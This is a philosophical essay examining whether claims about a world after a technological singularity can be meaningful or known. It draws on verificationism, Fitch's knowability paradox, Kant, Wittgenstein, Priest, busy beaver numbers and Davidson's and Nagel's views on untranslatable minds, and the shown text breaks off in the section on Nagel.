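The American logician Alonzo Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a review of about two pages, found a helper that does qualify. He needed three observation-statements, none of which entails another. Let O₁ be "the kettle is boiling", O₂ "the cat is asleep" and O₃ "the window is open". Let S be any sentence whatever, say "the Absolute is lazy". Now build the statement

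D = (not-O₁ and O₂) or (O₃ and not-S)

In words, either the kettle isn't boiling and the cat is asleep, or the window is open and the Absolute isn't lazy. The argument then has four steps.

1. Add O₁ to D. A boiling kettle rules out the first half of D, so the second half must be true, and the window is open. "The kettle is boiling" doesn't entail that alone. So D is directly verifiable and may serve as a helper.
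2. Add S to D. If the Absolute is lazy, the second half of D is false, so the first half must be true, and the cat is asleep.
3. If D alone doesn't entail that the cat is asleep, then S was needed to reach an observation-statement from a permitted premise. So S is indirectly verifiable.
4. If D alone does entail that the cat is asleep, each half of D must entail it, including "O₃ and not-S". The open window doesn't entail it alone. So not-S, together with an observation-statement, entails a new one, and not-S is directly verifiable.

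For any sentence S, either S or its denial meets Ayer's revised criterion. If the denial of a sentence has meaning, so does the sentence, so the criterion excludes no sentence as meaningless.

Carl Hempel, a philosopher close to the Vienna Circle, raised a simpler difficulty. "The cat is asleep and the Absolute is lazy" entails that the cat is asleep, which can be checked, so the whole sentence counts as meaningful even though its second half is nonsense.

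Church refuted one definition, and philosophers have since proposed several others, but critics have generally found ways around those too. A verificationist could also keep the idea without defining it, much as judges apply the word "reasonable" without a formula. But giving up the definition is a serious loss for anyone who wants to dismiss all claims about what happens after the singularity at once, because that requires a rule. By 1946 Ayer himself regarded his principle as a definition that others were free to reject, and thought that eliminating metaphysics would also require analyzing each metaphysical argument in detail. A critic of the singularity would likewise have to take the claims about it one at a time.

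### Past the cosmological horizon

Even if someone repaired the definition, some sentences that no one here could ever test would still seem to make perfect sense. Space is expanding, and the expansion appears to be speeding up. Light that sets out towards us from beyond a certain distance, called the cosmological horizon, will never arrive because the space still to be crossed grows too fast. If a spaceship crosses that horizon, the last messages its crew send from this side will reach Earth after a very long delay, and those they send from the other side will never reach it. The ship's image would grow redder and fainter without end, so people on Earth would never see it vanish. "The ship still exists", said after the crossing, is a sentence that no one on Earth could test but that seems to make sense.

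Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, discusses a photon (a particle of light) that he sends into the void between clusters of galaxies, where he expects it to hit nothing. He had earlier advised people to keep only beliefs that "pay rent" by telling them what to expect in experience, and the belief that the photon goes on existing doesn't seem to do this. He nevertheless thinks it silly to suppose that the photon disappears once he can no longer interact with it. Energy would not be conserved, and the photon's disappearance would have to depend on whether he could still interact with it.

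His solution is to distinguish the implied invisible from the additional invisible. We believe certain equations because they are simple and explain a vast number of observations. The equations imply that the photon continues to exist, so anyone who believes them has already accepted this and needs no separate belief about it. But someone who holds that a monster ate the photon has added an invisible event that no tested law implies.

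Yudkowsky supports this with a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories. A theory that takes n bits to write down starts with a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. Extra galaxies don't lower this probability if they obey the same equations, but extra laws do. Suppose it takes 20 more bits to write "and photons vanish at the horizon". The theory with that law then starts out about a million (2²⁰) times less probable than the theory without it. Both theories predict the same observations on Earth, so no evidence gathered here will ever change the ratio. Anyone who accepts this calculation has already treated "the photon vanished" as meaningful, because a meaningless sentence can't have a low probability.

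*This Territory Does Not Exist*, a reply to Yudkowsky, defends the verificationist view that beliefs are meaningless if they don't constrain what we expect to experience. Another verificationist, commenting on the photon post, argued that existence is a relation between things that interact, so the photon stops existing relative to Yudkowsky and no further question remains. On the verificationist view, people who disagree about the photon but expect the same experiences aren't really disagreeing.

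Yudkowsky answers by imagining that you can launch a ship of colonists who will cross the horizon before they settle and live happily. Whether the launch is worth the effort depends on whether they will still exist after they cross, though you will never find out. A verificationist can reply that this only reports a preference for launching ships, but the preference is hard to explain without the belief that the colonists will still exist. If you came to think that ships cease to exist at the horizon, you would stop wanting to launch them, even though you would expect to see the same things as before.

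The horizon cases refute the crude test that a claim has meaning only if it makes a difference to what the speaker will experience. They don't refute Schlick, because one can describe an observer in the photon's path without contradiction. They don't clearly refute Ayer's weak sense either, because experience makes the laws probable and the laws imply that the photon persists. *Seq Rerun No Logical Positivist I* similarly defends the positivists (the Circle's members and allies) by noting that they left room for deduction from tested generalisations.

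That discussion concerned another of Yudkowsky's examples, the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), he calls this claim meaningful and false. He suggests that we can talk about whatever we can reach by tracing causes and effects, forwards or backwards, from ourselves. I can refer to the ship beyond the horizon because I saw the shipyard that built it. This rule probably doesn't cover everything meaningful, since numbers have no causes, but it suits descendants well because, if posthumans ever exist, a chain of causes will run from us to them.

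### Who has to be able to check

Ayer wrote about what is significant "to any given person", while Schlick wrote about what is verifiable at all. Who must be able to check a claim matters greatly when the claim is about the future. Below, "check" means to look and see at the relevant place and time, rather than to infer the answer beforehand.

| Claim | The speaker, now | Somebody, at some time | An observer we can imagine |
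|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain in Bergen on 3 March 2050 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Posthumans will keep gardens in the year 3000 | No | Yes, if anyone is there | Yes |
| Nobody will be alive in the year 3000 | No | Not if it is true | Yes |
| The photon still exists past the horizon | No | No | Yes |
| The Absolute is lazy | No | No | No |

If a claim has meaning only when the speaker can check it now, claims about tomorrow's weather are meaningless, so nobody should accept that version of the requirement. If it is enough that someone can check the claim at some time, claims about the world after a singularity meet the requirement better than claims about the photon, because whoever is alive then can check them. The speaker doesn't have to live that long. A woman who leaves money to grandchildren not yet born knows what she hopes it will do for them, and one commenter on Yudkowsky's post saw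 no difference between this sort of case and that of the colonists.

The third claim in the table is a problem for that version too. Vinge's own guesses about what would follow the singularity included human extinction, and some people fear that nothing conscious would survive. If they are right, nobody will be there to confirm it. A theory that requires an actual observer would make a claim about the worst outcome meaningless, even though everyone who fears that outcome understands it. Allowing observers who are merely imaginable solves this problem, and it also makes nearly every claim about the posthuman world that anyone has explained meaningful.

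Claims about experiences that no human could have are harder. Biologists established by training bees that they respond to ultraviolet patterns on flowers, but never found out what, if anything, the patterns look like to a bee. Similarly, a human could have evidence that posthumans possess some sense we lack, for example if the posthumans reliably sorted objects that neither we nor our instruments could tell apart. "They will have sensations that we can't have" would then have a meaning for us. But suppose that the posthumans name one of these sensations. Schlick held that all explanation of words ends in showing somebody what a word applies to, and nobody could show us this sensation. A sentence containing its name could be perfectly clear to them and mean nothing to us. Verificationism therefore supports the critic on this point, which is much weaker than step 4. It implies that some sentences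 would be meaningless to us, but we could not have composed those sentences anyway, and we can still say that they may exist.

Aristotle's sea battle also involves waiting, but it has more to do with truth than with checking. If it is already true today that the battle will happen tomorrow, the admirals' deliberations seem pointless, because nothing they decide can make it false. They seem equally pointless if it is already false. On the usual reading, Aristotle denied that the prediction is already true or already false, but still accepted that "there will be a battle or there won't" is true. Many philosophers disagree with him because they think a statement can be true today because of what the admirals will freely choose tomorrow. Even if Aristotle was right, two sailors could bet on the battle, and each would know what had to happen for him to win. A sentence could therefore lack a truth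 value today and still have a clear meaning.

### If every truth could be known

A more cautious relative of verificationism concerns truth instead of meaning. It holds that every truth is knowable. If that were so, there could be no unknowable facts behind Vinge's wall. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that the principle has an absurd consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) recounts that he got the argument in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom scholars identified sixty years later as Alonzo Church.

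Kp means "somebody, at some time, knows that p", where "somebody" can be anyone who will ever live, including posthumans. The proof assumes that anyone who knows two things together knows each of them, and that nobody can know something false.

1. Every truth could be known: if p, then possibly Kp. (This is the principle on trial.)
2. Suppose that some truth q is never known: q and not-Kq.
3. Line 2 is itself a truth, so by line 1 somebody could know it: possibly K(q and not-Kq).
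4. Imagine that somebody does know it: K(q and not-Kq).
5. Then she knows each part: Kq, and K(not-Kq).
6. Whatever she knows is true, so from the second part, not-Kq. But line 5 also gives Kq, which is a contradiction.
7. So nobody knows what line 4 imagines. Lines 4 to 6 used nothing but logic and the two assumptions about knowledge, so it is impossible for anybody to know it.
8. Line 7 contradicts line 3. If line 1 is right, there can be no such q.
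9. So every truth is known by somebody at some time: if p, then Kp.

Hardly anyone believes line 9. Either it rained on a certain uninhabited island at noon on 1 May in the year 900 or it didn't, and presumably nobody will ever know which. In *SEP Entry Revised*, Salerno (2008) corrected a reader who thought that such ignorance could be certain only about the past and present. The claim is that some truths will never be known, however long people go on inquiring.

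If line 9 is false, so is line 1, and some truths are unknowable. For example, suppose it did rain on the island. Then "it rained there, and nobody ever knows that it did" is true, but nobody could know it, because anyone who learned the first half would make the second half false. Yet any English speaker understands the sentence. So a sentence can have meaning even if it describes something that nobody could ever know, which is as strong a sense of "unknowable" as Vinge could have wanted.

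A passing sailor could have known about the rain, however. Only the combination of the rain and everyone's ignorance of it is unknowable, so Fitch's proof gives no reason to believe in facts too deep for human minds. The proof also does not undermine Ayer's weak test, because an observation can bear on a truth that nobody can know. If sediment on the island pointed to a very wet spring in 900, for example, that would make it more probable that it rained and nobody will ever know.

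### Dummett and the replies to Fitch

Fitch's proof is a bigger problem for the English philosopher Michael Dummett than for Ayer. Dummett started from how people learn language. A child learns when to say "it's raining" from people who can tell whether it is, and shows she understands by saying it at the right times. Dummett doubted that anyone could acquire, or show, an understanding of conditions that might hold even though no one could ever detect them. He concluded that we understand a sentence by knowing what would justify asserting it, and that truth can't be entirely beyond our ability to verify it. Philosophers call this position anti-realism.

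Dummett accepted that undecidable sentences can have meaning, but he refused to assume that each must be either true or false. He would count "Posthumans will keep gardens" as meaningful because we can recognise a garden. A critic who adopted his view would therefore have no grounds for calling such claims meaningless.

Realists answer Dummett that people understand new sentences by combining words they have learned elsewhere. Someone who knows what "ship", "exists" and "farther away than any signal can travel" mean will understand the sentence about the ship past the horizon, even if nobody has shown her when to assert it. Anti-realists can reply that Schlick's phrase about the sky, "three times as blue", also combines familiar words, and a person may think she understands it when she doesn't. This is a good warning, but it counts against the sentence about the ship only if that combination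 of words also fails to make sense. Existing in a distant place seems to be the same thing as existing nearby, whereas nobody had settled what multiplying a colour would be.

Dummett and his followers also have answers to Fitch. Timothy Williamson pointed out in 1982 that an anti-realist can accept lines 1 to 8 and reject line 9. In intuitionistic logic, developed for mathematicians who identify truth with proof, showing that a statement can't be false doesn't show that it is true. Line 8 then yields only "if p, then not-not-Kp", which is weaker than "if p, then Kp". Dummett already had other reasons to prefer this logic, so using it here is less evasive than it looks.

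The anti-realist still has to accept that no truth is unknown, and can express our ignorance only by adding that not all truths are known, which sounds to most people like a contradiction. Worse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it follows that if nobody ever knows that p, then p is false. In the island example, if nobody ever knows that it rained, then it didn't rain, and if nobody ever knows that it failed to rain, then it didn't fail to rain. Those conclusions contradict each other, so the anti-realist must deny that the question stays undecided forever. Supporters of anti-realism reply by rewording the claim again, saying only that not every question gets decided. This is consistent, but it is hard to see why a lack of witnesses should affect whether it rained in the year 900.

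JC Beall argues, more radically, that some contradictions about knowledge may be true, so the clash at line 6 needn't be fatal. His evidence is the sentence "this sentence is unknown". If somebody knows it, it is true, so nobody knows it. This contradiction proves that nobody knows it. But that is what the sentence states, so by proving it we seem to have come to know it. Most philosophers would rather look for a mistake in that reasoning than accept a contradiction, but nobody has found one that everyone accepts.

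Others restrict the principle in line 1. Neil Tennant limits it to truths that somebody could know without contradiction, and Dummett at one time limited it to basic statements, from which people build more complicated ones. Either restriction stops the proof at line 3, since "it rained there, and nobody ever knows that it did" no longer falls under the principle. Critics complain that Tennant's version nearly amounts to saying that every truth is knowable except those that aren't. Dummett had a better reason for his restriction, because it fits his view that we learn the simple sentences first. But anyone who exempts the sentence about the island has understood it, and has allowed that it may be true although nobody could ever know it.

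## Whether a limit to knowledge can be stated without crossing it

Step 1 of the critic's argument, that our understanding fails after the singularity, seems to undermine itself because it is a claim about that time. Philosophers have raised this objection to claims about unknowable things for more than two centuries. The simplest version starts with N, the claim that nobody can know anything about X. Anyone who knows N knows something about X, namely that it is unknowable. But if N is true, nobody knows anything about X. So nobody can know N.

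N might still be true and unknowable, like the sentence about rain on the island in Fitch's proof, but then nobody is in a position to assert it. A believer can try to save N by saying that it is the only thing we can know about X, but she then has to explain why there are no other exceptions. People with good grounds for thinking that something can't be known usually know that it exists and have some idea why they can't know more.

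### Kant's things in themselves

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that we know objects only as they appear to us. We perceive everything in space and time and think about it with concepts such as cause and effect, all of which Kant considered part of the human way of knowing. He held that we can know nothing about a thing as it is apart from these, which he called the "thing in itself". Yet he also wrote that things in themselves affect our senses and so supply the material we arrange in space and time. To affect something is to cause a change in it, and Kant had said that we can gain knowledge through the concept of a cause only by applying it to appearances.

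Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi, one of Kant's first critics, complained that he had to restart the *Critique* year after year because he could not enter the system without presupposing the thing in itself, and could not stay in it with that presupposition. Gardner considers this perhaps the most intriguing comment anyone has made about Kant's idealism, and Chernov (2023), in *Friedrich Jacobi*, treats it as pointing to a fundamental contradiction. Hanson similarly objected to Vinge that the case for an unknowable future depended on knowing something about it.

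Kant had an answer of sorts in his distinction between thinking and knowing. He held that we may, and must, think of something behind the appearances, because otherwise there would be appearances with nothing that appears, but that we can't turn this thought into knowledge. Whether that satisfies Jacobi depends on how much the thought contains. "Something is there" contains little enough to count as a mere thought, but "something is there and it acts on us" looks like knowledge.

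G. W. F. Hegel, writing a generation later, claimed that to know a limit as a limit is already to be past it. A stone is not aware of its edges, but an animal that feels hunger is already related to the food it lacks. Hegel also thought the thing in itself very easy to know, because it is only the empty abstraction we create when we remove all of an object's properties in thought.

Hegel's claim about limits confuses being past a limit in thought with being past it in knowledge. A patient who wakes from an anaesthetic and looks at the clock knows that three hours are missing. She is past the limit of her memory in the sense that she can think about those hours and say when they began, but she has no idea what anybody said during them. Hegel is right that we can't recognise a limit without some thought of what lies beyond it, but we can have that thought and still know very little about what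 is there.

### A concept that only marks a boundary

In the second edition of the *Critique*, Kant distinguished two senses of "noumenon", his word for an object that the mind could grasp without the senses. In the positive sense, a noumenon is an object of a kind of perception that humans don't have. In the negative sense, it is a thing considered only as something we don't perceive through our senses. He called the negative noumenon a boundary concept. We use it to avoid assuming that what is true of appearances is true of everything, and it doesn't add any objects to the world. Similarly, a mapmaker who writes "not surveyed" across the edge of a sheet reports where the surveyors stopped without saying whether land or sea lies beyond.

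Kant also thought that we could locate the boundary without crossing it. A walker who thinks the ground is a flat plain learns only that there is always more of it. If he knows that he is on a sphere, he can measure one degree of its curve, which on Earth is about 111 kilometres, and multiply by 360 to find the circumference without travelling all the way around. Kant believed that he had similarly found the limits of human reason by examining how it works.

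People could also use "singularity" as a boundary concept. The word would then serve as a warning against assuming that a model fitted to human societies still holds once superhuman minds exist. This is good advice for an economist extrapolating a wage curve. It rests on a fact we can know without crossing the limit, since all our data about societies come from a world where humans were the cleverest creatures.

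Used this way, the word supports much less than Vinge wanted. Our data show only that the models are untested in such a world, not that they fail there. Nobody had tested Newton's law of gravity on Neptune before astronomers found the planet in 1846, and it worked. Anyone who argues that our models will fail has to make claims about what superhuman minds would do, and is then using the concept positively. The negative concept also gives no reason to call what lies beyond the limit strange, wonderful or terrible. Kant himself went further than the negative concept and argued that morality requires us to believe in God, freedom and immortality, all of which lie beyond his boundary.

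### Whistling

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related difficulty in the preface to his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). He wrote that to draw a limit to thinking, we would have to be able to think both sides of it, including what can't be thought. He therefore proposed to draw the limit within language, by working out which sentences make sense. Beyond that limit there would be only nonsense. His own sentences about language and the world fail this test, and near the end of the book he calls them nonsense too, comparing them to a ladder that the reader must throw away after climbing it. He still believed that some things we can't say show themselves.

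Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who knew Wittgenstein well, replied that "what we can't say we can't say, and we can't whistle it either". He compared this to a child who, when asked what he can't say, answers that he can't say "breakfast".

Ramsey's retort is a fair reply to anyone who calls the posthuman world indescribable and then tries to convey it by hints, as Vinge did with his "possible flavor of unknowability". But it doesn't apply to all talk of what we can't say. An English tourist can report that there is a Finnish word for the thing on his plate and that he can't pronounce it. He has picked out the word by describing it, without having to pronounce it.

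### Priest's pattern

The British philosopher Graham Priest thinks that such difficulties share a structure and that we can't get rid of them. In *Beyond the Limits of Thought*, he argues that describing the limits of thought leads to contradictions that are true. He told Adelson that he finds the phenomenon in every philosophical tradition he knows of (*Wittgenstein and the Paradoxes at the Limits of Language*, 2025).

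His pattern starts with a totality, Ω, such as everything that anyone can think of or define. It also needs an operation, δ, that takes any suitable collection x of things from Ω and produces a further thing, δ(x). Two conditions apply:

- *Transcendence*: δ(x) is not in x.
- *Closure*: δ(x) is in Ω.

There is no contradiction while x is only part of Ω. But if x is the whole of Ω, then δ(Ω) is outside Ω by the first condition and inside it by the second.

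One concrete case is a puzzle that Bertrand Russell credited to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian. Let Ω be the set of whole numbers definable in fewer than twenty English words.

1. Suppose that English has 100,000 words. Then there are fewer than 10⁹⁶ phrases of nineteen words or less, and most of them define nothing.
2. There are infinitely many whole numbers, so some have no definition that short. One of these is the smallest. Call it b. By the way we chose it, b is outside Ω.
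3. Now consider the phrase "the smallest whole number that no English phrase of fewer than twenty words defines". It defines b, and it has fourteen words. So b is inside Ω.

Priest accepts that b is both inside and outside. Most logicians trace the contradiction to the word "defines". If a language L has no word for "defines in L", the phrase in step 3 belongs to a richer language. The contradiction disappears because b has a short definition in that language but not in L. Priest objects that we seem to understand "defines" without naming a language each time, and that stating the solution requires talking about all languages at once. Others doubt that Berry's puzzle belongs with the paradoxes about sets. Ramsey separated those paradoxes from puzzles like Berry's in 1925, and *Russell's Schema, Not Priest's Inclosure* (2009) questions whether Priest's pattern fits puzzles about definability.

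The outcome of this argument matters little for claims about the singularity. Vinge's wall limits what present-day humans can foresee, which is much less than everything that can be thought. The phrase "ideas that nobody can express in today's English" is itself in today's English, but using it doesn't express any of those ideas, so closure fails and no contradiction follows.

### Knowing that something exists without knowing which

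In 1713 the Irish philosopher George Berkeley published a dialogue in which one speaker claims to conceive of a tree that nobody is conceiving of, and the other points out that he is conceiving of it himself. The first speaker concedes too soon, because he can believe that *some* tree in Siberia is unknown to everyone without having a particular tree in mind. This distinction is the main answer to the charge that stating a limit to knowledge crosses it. We can know that a thing exists, and how it relates to us, without knowing any of its details.

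Rescher (2009) argues in *The Reach of Ignorance* that claiming to know that one knows nothing is paradoxical, but that the claim that there are some things we don't know is as secure as knowledge gets. He calls a predicate "vagrant" if it certainly applies to something but nobody can identify an instance. One example is "a fact that nobody will ever consider". There are infinitely many facts about whether particular whole numbers are odd or even, so if only finitely many thinkers ever have finitely many thoughts each, they will miss nearly all of these facts. But nobody can identify one of the missed facts, because identifying it would require considering it.

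Such a claim contains no contradiction, but the reason we can't give an example varies from case to case. Rescher also discusses traffic lights and similar measures, which have saved many lives, though nobody can say whose. The reviewer of *Ignorance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this ignorance is necessary. It does seem to come from missing records, since a good enough reconstruction of one near miss could identify someone who was saved. Better records couldn't help with a fact that nobody will ever consider.

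"A consequence of superintelligence that nobody has thought of yet" is vagrant as well. We have good inductive grounds for believing that such consequences exist, since large inventions have always had consequences that no one foresaw. But I can't name one, because it would stop fitting the description as soon as I thought of it. People who live later may find them easy to name. The claim that the future holds such surprises is therefore modest and well supported, and it doesn't contradict itself.

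Vinge's intuition required facts for which humans could never acquire the concepts, and the counting argument gives no reason to believe in them. The parity of a very long number is a fact that people may never consider, but a child could understand it. Philosophers such as Thomas Nagel and Donald Davidson have disagreed about whether the idea of facts beyond human concepts makes sense.

### The busy beaver function

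Mathematicians have a case in which they can state exactly what is beyond reach. The Hungarian-American mathematician Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962, using the simple imaginary computers that we now call Turing machines. A machine of this kind has an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a fixed number of states. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right, and either enters a state or halts. These are the complete instructions for a machine with two states:

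| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, enter B | Write 1, move left, enter B |
| B | Write 1, move left, enter A | Write 1, move right, halt |

One two-state Turing machine, started on a tape of 0s, halts after six steps. Some other two-state machines run forever, but none that halts takes more than six steps. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting, if we start each one on a tape of 0s and ignore those that never halt. There are only finitely many n-state machines, so exactly one number fits this description for each n.

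The first five Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but they couldn't rule out another that runs longer before halting. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group, most of whose members had no university post, ruled this out in 2024. A computer program checked their proof, which covers 181,385,789 machines. Thirteen of them needed individual arguments, including one machine that settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

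In 1963 Radó called the situation for BB(4) "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof of its value twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that BB(5) is 47,176,870, but this has since been proved.

There is nevertheless a real limit here, because no program can compute BB(n) for every n:

1. Suppose that a program could. Then a machine with some fixed number of states, c, could read n from its tape, work out BB(2n), and count up to it one step at a time.
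2. Add n more states that first write n on the blank tape. The combined machine has n + c states and halts after more than BB(2n) steps.
3. Choose an n larger than c. The combined machine now has fewer than 2n states.
4. But no halting machine with fewer than 2n states runs for more than BB(2n) steps, since we could give it some unused states and count it among the machines with 2n. This is a contradiction, so there is no such program.

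The proof resembles Berry's puzzle but uses a small machine in place of the short phrase. Because everyone agrees on what a machine is, the proof avoids disputes over the word "defines", and the contradiction disproves the assumption in step 1. The same reasoning rules out a program that gives only an upper bound for each n. *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (Aaronson, 2020) presents computing such a bound as equivalent to solving Turing's halting problem, which is to decide for any program whether it ever stops.

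Mathematicians have still proved a good deal about these numbers:

- Each one is larger than the one before, and the sequence eventually outgrows every sequence that a program can compute.
- BB(6) is greater than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.
- BB(25) would in principle settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One machine with 25 states searches for a counterexample and halts only if it finds one, so we would just have to see whether it was still running after BB(25) steps.
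- Nobody can derive the value of BB(215) from the standard axioms of set theory, provided that those axioms are consistent.

### Six states and 215 states

In the bound for BB(6), 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. A second tower contains as many 10s as the value of the first, and a third contains as many 10s as the value of the second. BB(6) is greater than the value of the third tower. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a contributor known as mxdys found the machine behind this bound in June 2025. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that carving a digit into every atom in the cosmos would not get anyone measurably closer to writing out BB(6). We will never see its digits, but we have a proof that it is larger than a number we can describe in a line.

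To find the exact value, someone must determine whether each undecided machine halts. By 30 October 2026, 608 were left on mxdys's list, counting equivalent ones once. One of them, Antihydra, acts like two counters that start at 0 and 4. Each round, the first goes up by 2 if the second is even and down by 1 if it is odd, while the second grows by about half. The first five pairs are (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36). The machine halts only if the second counter is odd when the first is at 0. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, the first counter gains half a point per round on average and drifts away from 0. The wiki therefore classes the machine as "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously", but nobody has proved that it never halts. So even in pure mathematics, people can have good evidence about a question they may never settle.

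The machine behind the result about BB(215) goes through every proof in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory, and halts if it finds a contradiction. If someone derived the value of BB(215) from ZF, they could then prove in ZF that this machine never halts, by checking that it was still running after that many steps. This would amount to proving in ZF that ZF is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no such proof exists unless ZF is inconsistent.

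*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presents the first explicit machine of this general kind, which had 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records a long series of improvements, from 432 states in August 2025 to 215 on 21 October 2026. The true threshold must be at least six, because the proof of BB(5)'s value uses methods that ZF allows. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that the threshold is no higher than 20. After the new bound for BB(6), he wrote in the comments to *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his guess.

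The value of BB(215) can't be proved in ZF, but that doesn't make it unknowable. One 215-state machine halts only if ZF is inconsistent, so a mathematician who adds the axiom that ZF is consistent can immediately prove that it never halts. She may still be unable to prove whether other machines of that size halt.

The limit on programs also applies to AI systems, and to posthuman minds if they work by computation. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, used an AI system to find exact rules, somewhat like Antihydra's, for eleven more six-state machines. They point out that however sophisticated AI systems become, any given algorithm will fail to solve some busy beaver problems. Posthuman minds that work by computation may well find BB(6), but we already know, without being able to follow their thoughts, that they can't have a general method for finding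 busy beaver numbers.

The busy beaver function thus shows that we can know something about a subject even when we have no general way of finding out about it. In other respects it is less helpful for thinking about posthumans. BB(6) has an exact definition, so two people who disagree about it mean the same number, and every proof about it starts from that definition. "The world after superintelligence" leaves open how many superintelligent minds there are, what they want and whether any humans are left, so very little follows from the phrase by logic alone. The busy beaver function is also provably uncomputable, whereas nobody has proved that superintelligence would be beyond our understanding.

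## Whether there could be minds we cannot understand at all

If nobody on this side of Vinge's wall can know anything about the other side, the minds there must be impossible for us to understand, however much time or teaching we had. Minds that were only faster or better informed would not meet this condition, because patient people could catch up with them on at least a few points. Philosophers disagree about whether the idea of a mind we could not understand at all makes sense. Several participants in Hanson's 1998 debate thought that it does, but that humans are already too capable for any mind to be wholly beyond them.

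### Davidson on alien languages

The American philosopher Donald Davidson attacked the idea that there could be minds we cannot understand at all in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). A conceptual scheme is the set of concepts a person or culture uses to make sense of the world, and many writers had claimed that people who use one scheme may be unable to grasp another. Davidson noticed that they supported this claim with examples they could explain in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, explained in English what Hopi sentences mean in order to show that the Hopi language contained a metaphysics too alien to be matched with ours.

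Davidson made the claim precise by tying schemes to languages. If everything said in one language can be translated into another, speakers of the two share a scheme, so a different scheme would show up as a failure of translation. The failure is complete if no significant range of sentences can be translated, and partial if only some sentences can.

Suppose we receive signals from space and can't translate any of them. We recognise speech by working out that the speaker is asserting this or asking for that, which is already the start of a translation. So any reason to think nobody could ever translate the signals would be an equally good reason to think they weren't speech. Davidson believed this conclusion but thought it needed an argument, since otherwise it looks like a decision about how to use the word "language".

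He therefore asked what an untranslatable scheme could be doing. People say that schemes organise the world or that they fit it. Organising requires several things to organise. You can tidy a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts, but you would be baffled if somebody told you to leave those alone and organise the closet itself. If the aliens' scheme arranges objects, we should be able to pick out some of the same objects and begin translating from there. As for fitting the world, sentences that fit all the evidence there could ever be are simply true. An alien scheme would then be one that is largely true but untranslatable, and Davidson denied that we understand this combination. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a theory of truth for a language should yield a result like this for every sentence:

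"Schnee ist weiß" is true in German if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the sentence on the left. Davidson argued that without translation, we no longer know what it means to call the aliens' sentences true.

Davidson also considered whether we could learn of an untranslatable language indirectly. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. Many small differences between languages would then add up to one that we couldn't bridge. Davidson asked how we would know that a Saturnian was translating. If the Saturnian seemed to tell us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood his word for "translate". The same doubt applies to a chain of ever more enhanced minds, each able to explain the next.

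Davidson's reasoning works well against someone who calls a noise profound, but less well as an argument that no mind produced the noise. In his reply to Nielsen, Vinge allowed that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence, and might take it for "just another force of nature". We would then have no grounds for calling it a mind, even though it was one. To exclude this case, Davidson needs his claim about truth. But that claim leaves the possibility open, because Tarski's test requires a translation into the language of whoever states the theory, and that could be a posthuman.

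Which English we have to translate into also matters. Nobody in 1400 could have translated a modern genetics textbook into the English of the day, but the textbook is still meaningful. Davidson can answer that a clever reader in 1400 could have learned the new terms and extended his English until the translation worked. That is fair, but the test then becomes whether we could understand a posthuman language by adding concepts to our own, which is the point in dispute.

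When translation fails only partly, we still understand some of what the speaker says. Davidson's example uses ketches and yawls, sailing boats that differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails past and your companion admires "that handsome yawl". Either he has misjudged the position of the mast or he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyes and a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently. You have to work out his meaning and his beliefs together, which you can do only by assuming that he is right about most things. This assumption is called the principle of charity. Because we can often explain a puzzling remark by either a difference in concepts or a difference in opinion, Davidson concluded that nothing could force us to say that a speaker has a different conceptual scheme. He added that we can't intelligibly say that everyone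 shares one scheme either.

This tells us how to describe the sentences that resist translation, but it doesn't make them easier to translate. A seven-year-old who overhears her parents talking to an accountant may gather that they owe money and that everyone is angry about it, without knowing what a deferred tax liability is. She shares most of her everyday beliefs with the accountant, as charity requires, and still can't follow the part that matters. The weak reading of Vinge's wall requires only this kind of partial failure to understand. The strong reading requires complete failure, and Davidson has at least made it hard to say what could count as evidence for that.

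### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that what exists and what we can think about are different things, and that much more may exist than we can think about. He pointed out that someone with a permanent mental age of nine will never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, or Gödel's theorem, though other people do. He then imagined a world in which everybody is like that. One of them wonders whether there are truths that none of them could ever grasp. A neighbour tells him that this makes no sense, because nobody could put such truths into any language they know. The neighbour is wrong, because Maxwell's equations hold in their world too. Nagel thought that we could be in the same position.

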